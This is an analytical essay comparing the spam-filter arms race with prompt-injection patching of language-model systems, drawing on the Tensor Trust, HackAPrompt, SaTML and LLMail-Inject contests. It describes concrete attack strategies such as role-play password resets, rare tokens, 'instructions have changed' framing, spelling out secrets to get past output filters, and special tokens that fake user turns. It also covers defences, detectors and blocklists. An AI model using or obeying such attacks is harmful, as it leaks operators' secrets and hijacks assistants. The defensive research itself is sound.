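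OpenAI's cycle of finding and patching attacks on its Atlas browser follows similar reasoning. The company expects to raise attackers' costs but never to finish the work. Graham (2002) gives the clearest statement of this view in *A Plan for Spam*, which treats spammers as businesses. At best, spam drew about 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, and it was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. If filters became good enough, he predicted, "it will stop working, and the spammers will actually stop sending it".

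### Hand-written rules

The first spam filters worked much like prompt patches. Someone noticed a feature of spam and wrote a rule against it. Graham spent about six months writing such rules, and they worked well at first. Just looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages, as the shop's ban on poems also does.

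SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, has a list of rules that each add points to a message's score, and it marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) compared six releases from October 2002 to June 2009. Over that time the developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, which reduced the list from 655 rules to 475.

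The researchers ran all six releases on 2.2 million spam messages that arrived between 1998 and 2010. The rules introduced in each release matched less spam after the release date than before it, except for those in the last release, which was probably too new for spammers to have reacted to. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release in over 65% of the spam from 2006, but in less than 30% of the spam from 2007. It may still have blocked the rest, because a message can match fewer rules and still score enough points for the filter to block it.

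The upkeep did help catch more spam. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases would have caught them. Weighting the groups by size suggests that the 2002 rules would have caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 rules about 87%. The second figure makes the 2009 rules look better than they were, though, because their writers had already had the chance to see most of that spam.

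### Tricks that died out and tricks that lasted

In a 2006 study, Pu and Webb tracked how often spammers used particular techniques. Some techniques went extinct after filters began to detect them, while others coexisted with the filters. Guerra and colleagues built on this study and found both patterns in a larger archive. After SpamAssassin added a rule against subject lines in capitals, their share of spam fell from 13% to 1%, and one kind of faulty message identifier fell from 23% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages and formally defined the patterns, including a third category for complex trends.

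A technique's decline does not prove that a rule caused it. One set of spam tricks, which used a web page's formatting code to disguise words, began to decline at the end of 2003. Pu and Webb thought filters had driven these tricks out. Guerra and colleagues agreed, because SpamAssassin's rules against them appeared in 2004. Those rules came too late to have started the decline, although other filters might have started it.

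Differences in how hard tricks are to abandon may explain part of the pattern. Spammers can easily switch to writing subject lines in lower case. Five of the ten lasting techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself, which is harder to change for spammers who use hijacked computers. If this is right, prompt patches will drive out styles of attack that attackers can easily replace, but will do less against the features an attack needs to work.

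Many spammers also didn't adapt. About 41% of the archive was "classical" spam that even the 2002 rules caught more often than not, and roughly 20% of the newest spam was still of this kind. Guerra and colleagues also summarise a 2004 analysis of 2,500 messages in which Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. But *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, examined 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and describes spam as continually changing. Both can be right if some spammers keep using old tricks while others try new ones.

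Old patches can be worth keeping. The kind of spam that the January 2007 release detected best became more common again in 2010, after its successor had dropped 253 rules. Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed that the newer release missed it. A developer who shortens a long system prompt similarly risks the return of attacks that the deleted instructions had blocked.

### Counting words

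Graham gave up writing rules and let a program count words instead. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it calculated from the counts how likely a message containing each word was to be spam. To judge a new message, the program took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 50% and combined them. For two words with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the combined probability is

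*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂))

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 97% probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 99% probability. Together, the two words give a probability of 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. The program also counted some words as evidence that a message was legitimate. "Continuation" and "describe" each had a spam probability of 1%, because they appeared in his correspondence about programming and never in his spam.

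| Words in the message | Probability that it is spam |
|---|---|
| sex | 97% |
| sex, sexy | 99.97% |
| sex, sexy, continuation | 97% |
| sex, sexy, continuation, describe | 25% |

Graham treated any message with a spam probability above 90% as spam. He reported missing fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages without losing any legitimate mail, although he tested the filter only on his own mail.

Graham compared most earlier defences to pesticides that breed resistant insects, and expected his own filter to last longer because it could update itself. When spammers misspelled a word to get past a rule, the misspelling soon became stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, since nobody else wrote it that way. No one had to notice the trick or write a patch. He also wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail, so that a message adjusted to get past one filter might not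 get past another.

### Images and innocent words

Spammers also found ways around filters that count words. *The game goes on* (2006), a conference talk on spam techniques, describes messages that consisted entirely of an image, which left these filters no words to count. Spammers randomly varied the image from one copy to the next.

Spammers also added innocent words, which works for the reason the table shows. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it takes to get half of all blocked spam through. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which combines words roughly as Graham's filter does. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets the weights of all the words together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as it can.

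Random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers already used them. Words that were common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best such list, 112 words were enough against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the other. An attacker who could send test messages and see which the filter blocked needed far fewer words.

| Attack | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
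|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search | about 3,000–4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search | about 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary testing, but an attacker with feedback could beat it more easily than the other filter. Someone choosing between them on ordinary test results alone would have picked the one more vulnerable to adaptive attack.

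Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. The researchers then added 5,000 messages to the training data, with the spam among them disguised in the same way, and both filters again blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the attacker did not search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which is the race that the upkeep view describes.

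Retraining also gives attackers a new way to disrupt a filter. Nelson reports that someone who controls 1% of the training messages can make a filter unusable by filling those messages with ordinary words, which causes the filter to block legitimate mail. A developer who patched a prompt after every reported attack could have a similar problem, since a few staged attacks phrased like normal requests might lead the developer to add rules that turn real customers away.

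### A contest that does not settle

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed this contest as a game between a spammer and a filter's owner. In one version, the spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and pays one point for each word added to it. The owner gains a point for each message sorted correctly, loses one for each spam message let through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. The game then goes like this:

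1. The owner trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter.
2. The spammer, who knows the filter's probabilities, works out the cheapest way to disguise each message and uses it if it costs less than the message would gain.
3. The owner works out which spam messages the spammer could have disguised as each message that arrives, and adds up their probabilities.

If *x*′ is the message that arrives and *x* is a message before the spammer changed it, the third step uses

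*P*(*x*′ arrives | spam) = sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the spammer would turn into *x*′

The researchers tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages. With the 10-point penalty, the ordinary filter missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The revised filter missed 93. The revised filter had more trouble when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

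These results show how much a defender can gain by anticipating an attack instead of waiting for it, but they depend on the defender knowing exactly what the spammer will do. Lowd and Meek criticise the game for giving the spammer complete knowledge of the original filter but no knowledge of the revised one.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep playing, the owner's score kept alternating between two levels. Innocent words became evidence of spam once the spammer had added them to enough messages, so the spammer switched to others. The first words began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. In every round the revised filter still did better than an ordinary one. The researchers proved that a simplified version of the game always has a stable outcome, but finding it requires perfect knowledge of how likely every possible message is. They expected such filters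 to "always require regular human intervention".

### What a sale costs a spammer

If upkeep works by making attacks unprofitable, the effect should show in spammers' profits. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the returns from spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent it. They changed the links in some of its messages so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised sites.

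In 26 days, the computers the researchers monitored tried to send about 348 million advertisements for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted an estimated 24% of them, and spam filters then removed most of those. Of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' test accounts, Gmail put about 1 in 15,000 in the inbox, Yahoo about 1 in 58,000 and Hotmail none, although these figures cover only one campaign. The advertisements led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages.

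The cost of a sale depends on what it costs to send a message (*c*), the share of messages that reach an inbox (*d*) and the share of those that lead to a sale (*r*):

cost per sale = *c* / (*d* × *r*)

Halving the share of spam that reaches an inbox doubles the cost of each sale. Kanich and colleagues cite a price of just under $80 per million messages to hire someone to send spam. The table compares this with an invented figure of $3 per million for botnet owners who send their own. The average purchase was close to $100, and the spammer's commission was about half of that.

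| Messages reaching inboxes | Sales | Cost per sale at $80 per million | Cost per sale at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 28 | about $990 | about $37 |
| Half as many | 14 | about $2,000 | about $74 |
| A tenth as many | about 3 | about $9,900 | about $370 |

At $80 per million messages, the campaign would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, and that spammers with such thin margins might be vulnerable to new defences. In the invented example, if half as many messages are delivered, a profit of about $13 per sale becomes a loss of $24.

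Yet spammers did not stop, although Graham had hoped they would. Kanich and colleagues write that defences had changed how spammers worked without significantly changing the problem, and that filters had led them to send even more, with estimates of over 120 billion messages a day. One reason is that a botnet's main expense is probably programmers' wages, which don't rise with the number of messages, so its owners can respond to a better filter by sending more at a lower average cost per message. The filters were valuable because they kept most spam out of people's inboxes, but they did not make the spam business unprofitable.

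Savage (2013), who worked on *Spamalytics*, gives figures for the affiliate programmes that supply spammers with online shops and handle the orders. Direct costs were 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If direct costs fall in proportion to sales and indirect costs stay fixed, such a programme would have to lose about 56% of its sales before it stopped making a profit.

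The spammers' weak point was their banks. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the business from the email to the delivery of goods, using nearly a billion web links from three months of spam and more than 100 purchases. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, and notes that spammers rarely switched because of the cost. It also warns that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

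Rewording a message costs a spammer almost nothing, but finding a new bank is expensive. The shop could use the same approach by making the discount code work only from a staff account. Customers who got the code out of the assistant would then be unable to use it, however they had phrased the request.

### How prompts differ from email

Spammers make money from a tiny share of the messages they send, so a filter that lets a few through does little harm. An attacker who wants a company's confidential emails needs only one success. If those emails are worth £100,000 and each attempt costs £1, the attacker profits on average unless fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts succeed. Even the most resistant model in He and Zharmagambetov's contest failed about 1 time in 200. A single leak of the discount code can also do serious harm. If the first customer to get it posts it online and 500 people each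 save £20, the leak costs the shop £10,000. The comparison with spam fits better when an attacker plants the same hidden command in thousands of emails and gains a little from each success.

Mail providers also get far more feedback. Hotmail's users labelled half a million messages for the filters that Lowd and Meek tested, while the shop's developer had one poem to learn from. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that had reached at least 10% of the total. Waiting that long is sensible when the attack is only a nuisance, but it is much too late to protect a secret. A prompt's owner can act faster, but only after noticing the attack.

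Spam rules are also easier to maintain than prompt patches, which can weaken each other. Each SpamAssassin rule adds the same number of points regardless of which other rules match, so its developers can test or remove rules one at a time.

Finally, mail providers can judge the sender as well as the message. Kanich and colleagues found 81% of 40,864 hijacked computers on a widely used blacklist of addresses that had sent spam. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam. Half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Guerra and colleagues had to switch off SpamAssassin's blacklist checks because they no longer had the old lists, so their results leave out part of what protected real inboxes.

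Rewording a message does not get it past a blacklist, which blocks messages by the address they come from. Storm's software already gave every recipient a slightly different message in 2008, and a language model can vary messages more convincingly, but neither changes that address. Similarly, the shop can block a customer's account, and a developer can restrict which websites an assistant reads. A prompt patch on its own has no such protection against easy rewording.

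## Are new attacks mostly variants of old ones?

Attackers can easily reword a blocked attack, but this matters less if a patch stops the whole family of attacks. How well patching can work therefore depends on how many new attacks belong to old families.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that recorded both the attacks and the defences they targeted. Each player owns a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, and writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The model should reply "access granted" to anyone who enters the code and to nobody else. An attacker, who can't see any of this, submits a text, which the game places between the two instructions. If the model replies with exactly "access granted", the attacker takes part of the balance. Otherwise the defender earns a small reward.

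The game rejects any defence that doesn't grant access when the correct code is entered, because otherwise players could win by making the model refuse everyone. Attackers can either hijack the model, so that it grants access without the code, or extract the code and then enter it. Many players made extraction possible by writing the code into their instructions, as the shop did with its discount code.

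The 2023 preprint came with 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences, all for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The final version, which Toyer and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference, has more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences.

### How attacks spread

Players could read a log of every attack on their account, with the attack's full text and the model's reply. The designers wanted players to use the log to repair their defences, and expected them to copy the attacks that had worked. Players did both, and also took successful attacks apart and added the useful pieces to their own.

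Toyer and colleagues tracked the main attack strategies over nine weeks. At first most players simply asked for access or for the instructions. Later they switched to a role-play in which the model was a door with a new password. They then turned to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat, which often made it ignore the defender's instructions. Each strategy tended to spread until most active accounts could resist it. Defenders seem able to converge on resistance to one family of attacks, but they seem to need to keep patching indefinitely as new families appear.

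Some of the variety in the data comes from the game's rules. Leading players kept using the same attacks on weakly defended accounts, so the designers made them follow restrictions, such as writing without vowels, when attacking lower-ranked players.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured copying in the full set of records from June 2023 to February 2024. When an attack broke a player's own defence, the player used it against someone else within a week 10% of the time. The rate was only 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating among similar players but had not reached that player. Chen and colleagues also traced the source of each attack's text. The table covers about 300,000 attacks, including 18,817 successful hijacks.

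| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The attacker had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Other players had used the text before | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| The attacker was the first to use the text | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

About 52% of successful hijacks therefore used a text identical or very similar to one already in the game. The true share of variants is probably higher, because the bottom row would include any old technique written in entirely new words. New texts failed far more often than copied ones, but players tried so many that new texts still accounted for almost half of the successes.

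### Sixteen strategies or 121,226 families

To find out what the attacks had in common, Toyer and colleagues took 3,912 different texts that had apparently succeeded, 2,326 at extraction and 1,586 at hijacking. They sorted the texts into 41 topics with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the word fragments that tend to occur together. They then read ten random examples from each topic, dropped the topics that made no clear sense and merged similar ones, which left 16 strategies.

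| Strategy | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Ask directly for access or for the instructions | 374 |
| Start with the same characters repeated many times | 304 |
| Have the model begin with set words, then print its instructions | 221 |
| Suggest that the text so far was ambiguous or wrong | 193 |
| Tell the model that its instructions have changed | 161 |
| Ask for program code or a manual | 126 |
| Have the model play a door with a new password | 109 |
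| Include the rare token | 83 |
| Eight smaller strategies, including poems and binary code | 268 |

These counts add up to 1,839, so the 16 strategies cover at most 47% of the attacks. The rest did not fit any topic well enough, or belonged to topics that Toyer and colleagues dropped. They describe the counts as very rough.

The method also removed rare attacks by design. It excluded topics with ten or fewer attacks, and the hijacking sample left out any text that players had tried on only one account. A Good-Turing estimate depends on the number of families seen exactly once, and the table can't contain any such families. The table shows that some strategies were very popular, but not how often a new one turned up.

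Chen and colleagues sorted the attacks by wording instead. They broke each text into overlapping strings of five characters and compared texts by

similarity = strings found in both texts / strings found in either text

A text joined an existing family if its similarity to the family's first member was at least 0.6. This rule sorted 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 families. Most of these texts had failed, unlike those Toyer and colleagues sorted, but this alone can't explain such a large difference. A research assistant checked pairs of texts and found that 98% of pairs from the same family used the same technique, but so did 73% of 30 pairs that had narrowly missed being in the same family. Many of the families are evidently the same trick in different words.

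Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, list 29 attack techniques, based on earlier research and more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 participants in the HackAPrompt competition. They merged techniques that seemed redundant, renamed others and added those that participants had invented. GPT-4's labels for a sample of the prompts matched their own only about 75% of the time.

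One new technique was to pad the input with thousands of extra tokens, which left the model room for only a very short reply. Participants needed this because ChatGPT kept adding words after the target phrase, which counted as a failure in the contest. New families of attacks were still appearing in 2023, at least when a contest gave people a reason to look for them.

### What players' patches stopped

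Toyer and colleagues also read a sample of successful defences. The players who wrote them often did some of the following:

- stated exactly what the model should reply to the correct code and to anything else
- warned it not to follow instructions in the user's text
- gave it a role, such as a security system
- marked where the user's text began and ended
- repeated the instructions or added examples.

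Some also listed particular attacks. One player banned poems, chat logs and scripts in several named programming languages, a much broader version of the shop's "no poems" patch.

Many defences worked only because of quirks in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Players had tested them on that model and had no reason to make them work on others. For their benchmark, the researchers kept only defences that accepted the correct code on at least two of three models. They also removed near-duplicates and defences with long codes, which reduced about 39,000 distinct defences to 3,839. Even the remaining defences often failed on models not used in the selection. GPT-4 accepted the correct code 82% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 2 and 19% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Claude models sometimes declined to act as a security system. A developer who changes models could therefore lose honest users as well as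 protection against attacks.

Chen and colleagues used the game's timestamps to partly check whether players' later defences held up better. They found 12,531 cases in which a family of attacks first hijacked an account. In 27% of them the owner came back within a week, and 78% of those owners changed their defence. Of these changes, 91% were prompt patches that rewrote the instructions.

Attacks from the same family succeeded in 52% of attempts on the account before the change and 22% afterwards. Against other players, their success rate barely moved (25% before, 26% after), so the patches evidently helped. But they did not reliably stop even the attack that had prompted them. Attempts using exactly the same text still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 86%. One reason may be that only 42% of the owners who came back tested their own defence against the attack, or a close variant, within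 the week.

These averages mix different accounts before and after the change. For a stricter comparison, Chen and colleagues used 203 cases in which attacks from the same family targeted both the patched account and other accounts in both periods. The success rate against the patched account fell by 24.5 percentage points more than the rate against the others. They then repeated the calculation with looser and stricter definitions of a family.

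| Later attacks counted | Extra fall in success rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same text | 47.4 | 35.9 to 60.9 |
| Very similar texts (0.8 or more) | 37.8 | 26.9 to 50.1 |
| Similar texts (0.6 or more) | 24.5 | 13.3 to 36.2 |
| Loosely similar texts (0.5 or more) | 16.5 | 6.2 to 29.0 |

Patches helped less against attacks that were less like the original. This is consistent with partial overfitting, although the rows draw on different sets of cases and some intervals overlap. Players also chose when to patch, and attackers chose whether to come back, so the patches may not explain the whole drop.

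Chen and colleagues did not test the patched defences against new families of attacks, which would best distinguish convergence from overfitting. They suggest running revised defences against a fixed set of attacks. Researchers could use the game's records to test each player's successive defences against a fixed set of strategies that appeared only later.

### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues tested a classifier that was retrained after one example of each jailbreak strategy. It stopped nearly all new attacks, but altered attacks kept about 6.4% of their original success rate, compared with only 0.4% for unaltered ones. The alterations were fairly mild, such as using Morse code in place of other ciphers or hiding a harmful request in an unfinished paragraph instead of an unfinished table or script.

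The researchers compared five defences on three models. One defence had a language model write text patterns that matched the known attacks, then blocked any message containing them. With a single example per strategy, the patterns reduced the success rate of unaltered attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the classifier on altered ones because they matched the original wording too closely.

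The defence closest to a prompt patch added a short reminder of the model's principles to the user's message. When the defences had only the original examples to learn from, this did better than either the classifier or the patterns. Once the researchers added the machine-written imitations, the average success rate of attacks against the classifier, counting both altered and unaltered attacks, fell from 12% to about 1.3%, while the reminders hardly improved. So a written instruction may be a good first response to a new attack, but a classifier can make much better use of many similar examples. The comparison slightly overstates how well prompt patching works, because the system chose a reminder to suit each message from a collection, whereas a system prompt has to include all its patches at once.

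Peng and colleagues' altered attacks were static. Testing on jailbreaks in the order people used them would be more realistic. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. When they trained a classifier on the first month and didn't update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

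Retraining the classifier every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. However, repetition was inevitable because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to how popular each was on a jailbreak-sharing website at the time. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the classifier, and they expected it to do badly against an entirely new technique.

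### What a short list of strategies implies

People can also create new attacks by combining old strategies. Schulhoff and colleagues found that almost all the injections in HackAPrompt contained two or more instructions. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks as combinations of reusable skills. They could explain unseen jailbreaks as combinations of a few earlier skills, and they report that the explanations improved as they covered more skills. This supports the idea that attackers mostly recombine techniques they already have.

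Whether combining strategies helps an attacker depends on how the strategies work together. Sixteen strategies make 560 possible combinations of three. Suppose a developer has patched 12 of the 16. If an attack needs all three of its strategies to work, patching any one of them stops it, so only 4 of the 560 combinations (0.7%) still succeed. If it needs only one to work, 340 (61%) still succeed.

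Real attacks are somewhere in between. Toyer and colleagues describe attacks in which one part gets the model to disregard the opening instruction and another gets it to produce particular words. The attack needs both parts, but there are several ways to do each. To stop it, a developer has to block every way of doing one of the parts. This gives the shop another reason to prefer the broad patch to the ban on poems.

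A short list of strategies is still useful because developers can test each new prompt against all of them. But a short list is weak evidence that attackers are running out of ideas, because researchers who merge similar attacks and drop rare ones will get a short list whatever attackers do. Knowing a strategy also doesn't mean that a patch can stop it. The most common strategy on the Tensor Trust list was simply asking, which any defender could have foreseen.

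## Do patches stop attacks that their authors have not seen?

Chen and colleagues' study of Tensor Trust did not establish how well revised defences resist new families of attacks. Three other contests come closer to answering this, and they differ in what the defenders knew about the attacks. In one, defenders had to finish their defences before anyone attacked them. In another, the organisers revised the defences once, after receiving hundreds of thousands of attacks. In the third, teams revised their systems between tournaments.

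### Defences fixed in advance

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest held for SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. The organisers put a secret of six letters and digits into the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Defending teams tried to stop the model from revealing it, using any of three tools:

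- extra instructions in the system prompt
- an output filter written in Python, which could change or block a reply
- a second language model that checked or rewrote the reply.

Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the models still did ordinary tasks well. Defenders could not change anything after that. Attackers could practise on every defence as much as they liked, with a random secret in place of the real one. When they tried to extract the real secret, each chat lost them points, and they had ten guesses per defence.

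Attackers broke every defence at least once. The defences look much weaker when successes are counted by team rather than by chat. Only 5,461 of the 137,063 chats (4%) led to a correct guess, but in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence (51%), the team got the secret. On average, 27 teams attacked each defence and 14 broke it. Each pairing lasted 116 chats on average, so a team could fail many times and still get the secret.

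Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker sent more than one message. About 32% of successful chats contained at least two messages from the attacker, compared with 18% of unsuccessful ones. Some successful attackers began with harmless questions, which seemed to make the model more cooperative later. A developer who tests a patch by replaying only the last message of a logged attack would miss this effect.

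Nobody patched anything during the attacks, so the contest shows how well people can prepare for attacks they haven't seen. These defenders had an easier job than most because they knew exactly what they were protecting, a short string that a program could search for.

### What the filters gave away

All three winning defences put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys for the model to reveal instead of the real one. One team, Hestia, expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt, so it labelled a decoy as the first. Its output filter then removed the secret and the decoys from replies, even when a character was missing, and put the rest into capitals, which hid which letters of the secret were capitals. A second model restored normal capitalisation so that ordinary answers stayed readable.

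Attackers got past both the decoys and the filters. The decoys never changed, so attackers who kept receiving the same wrong strings guessed that they were decoys and told the model to ignore them. To get around the filters, attackers had the model describe the secret character by character, including whether each letter was a capital, so that the reply revealed the secret without containing it. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that an attacker "can just try until the filter is bypassed", while the defender can't constantly update the filter.

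Some filters even helped attackers. If the shop adds an output filter that replaces any reply containing the staff code with an apology, a customer with several possible codes can get the assistant to repeat each one, and the one that produces an apology is the staff code. Some teams in the contest exploited defences in this way to check possible secrets without using any of their ten guesses.

A filter reveals less if it treats decoys and the real secret alike. Another winning team, WreckTheLine, built a filter that returned the user's own message whenever a reply contained the secret or one of five decoys. But the rules allowed ten guesses, so an attacker who had identified all six strings could have tried each one.

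Defenders also tended to think alike, and many participants correctly assumed that other teams would build defences similar to their own. Hestia and WreckTheLine were both in the top three for attack and defence. Similar thinking may also let attackers guess a shop's patches without seeing its prompt.

### A contest that patched halfway through

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), organised by researchers at Microsoft, is the closest of the three to the patch cycle. Participants wrote emails to a simulated person who used an AI assistant to read them. The person asked the assistant for a summary of recent emails or for information on some topic. An attack succeeded if the email reached the model, got past any detectors, and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

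Participants could not see the assistant's reply, but the contest website showed which of these stages each submission had passed. The organisers also explained how each defence worked, though they kept the system prompt secret. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so participants could adapt their attacks as often as they liked.

The first phase ran for eight weeks from December 2024 and had 40 challenges. Each combined one of four email setups, one of two models (Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two) and one of five defences:

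- **Spotlighting** marks the emails as data and instructs the model not to follow anything in them. It is the only one of the five that works purely through the prompt.
- **Prompt Shield** is a Microsoft classifier that looks for injections in the text.
- **TaskTracker** compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, looking for signs that its task has changed.
- **The LLM judge** is a second language model prompted to look for injections.
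- **All of them combined.** An attack has to beat every defence at once.

About 24,400 submissions got the assistant to produce exactly the right message to the right address, but the detectors flagged about 21,400 of them, or 88%. Attackers also found it hard to get the assistant to act without alerting a detector. The assistant tried to send something in response to 19% of flagged emails, but only 4% of unflagged ones.

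Spotlighting was less effective than most of the detectors. In the setup where attackers also had to steal a figure from another email, 53% of the teams that tried to beat spotlighting on GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded, compared with 60% for Prompt Shield, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defenses combined. With Phi-3, spotlighting stopped nearly every attack in the setups with many emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not handle the formatting. If so, it may have ignored the attacks only because it couldn't read the emails properly.

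### What the organisers changed

The organisers strengthened the defences before the second phase, which ran for five weeks from March 2025. They made five main changes:

1. They added a blocklist of sentences from successful attacks in the first phase, which also covered paraphrases.
2. They put new defensive instructions in the prompt for every challenge, along with markers separating the user's request from the emails.
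3. They rewrote the judge's prompt.
4. They updated Prompt Shield and ran TaskTracker on newer models.
5. They removed special tokens from incoming emails. Many of the best teams had used these to make part of an email look like a new message from the user.

The blocklist was an attempt to stop attacks similar to known ones. For each known sentence, GPT-4o-mini wrote a number of paraphrases. A program then converted all the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how far each paraphrase was from the original. The blocklist rejects a new sentence if

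distance(new sentence, known sentence) ≤ distance(known sentence, its furthest paraphrase)

Each known sentence therefore gets its own limit. If GPT-4o-mini has written *k* paraphrases of a sentence, the chance that its next one will be further from that sentence than all the others is 1/(*k* + 1), or 1% with 99 paraphrases. This holds only for paraphrases produced in the same way. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing against attackers who adapt or who write differently from GPT-4o-mini.

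The judge's new prompt was a true prompt patch, because the organisers gave a language model the attacks that had got past the judge and told it to refine the prompt. The original prompt had a definition of an injection and a question about whether the requests in each email fitted a business setting. The new one added a long list of warning signs, such as text after an email's apparent ending and words run together like computer commands. Many of these look like descriptions of particular attacks from the first phase. But the new prompt also included a broad test of whether an email was addressed to a person or to a computer system. Its instruction to flag anything doubtful makes mistakes with harmless emails more likely.

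### What happened in the second phase

Successful submissions fell from 3,018 of 370,724 (0.8%) in the first phase to 306 of 90,916 (0.3%) in the second. Nobody succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined.

The organisers' leaderboard shows which defences attackers could still beat. The table gives the number of teams that had beaten each one in the simplest setup, which had only two emails, by an unspecified date in the second phase.

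| Defence, with the new instructions in place | Teams that beat it on Phi-3 | Teams that beat it on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 23 | 6 |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3 | 19 | 5 |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3.5 | 16 | 4 |
| TaskTracker using Phi-4 | 13 | 3 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 3 |
| All combined | 3 | 0 |

Every row includes the new defensive instructions, so they could not stop all new attacks even when combined with a detector. The choice of model and detector made a large difference.

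Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on the emails that had made the assistant try to send a message, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second.

| Detector | Share of first-phase attacks caught | Share of second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based classifier v1 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text-based classifier v2 | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker Phi-3 14B | 76.1% | 89.6% |
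| TaskTracker Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker Phi-4 14B | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM Judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The two rows for Prompt Shield, the text-based classifier, separate the effect of the update from the effect of the new attacks. On the same attacks, the updated version caught 6 to 7 percentage points more than the old one. But each version caught 18 to 19 points less in the second phase than in the first, so the updated version caught a smaller share of the new attacks than the old version had caught of the earlier ones.

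The judge also did worse on the newer attacks, with the share it missed rising from 0.6% to 3.5%. The increase can't show whether its new prompt was better than the old one, because the results do not compare the two prompts on the same attacks.

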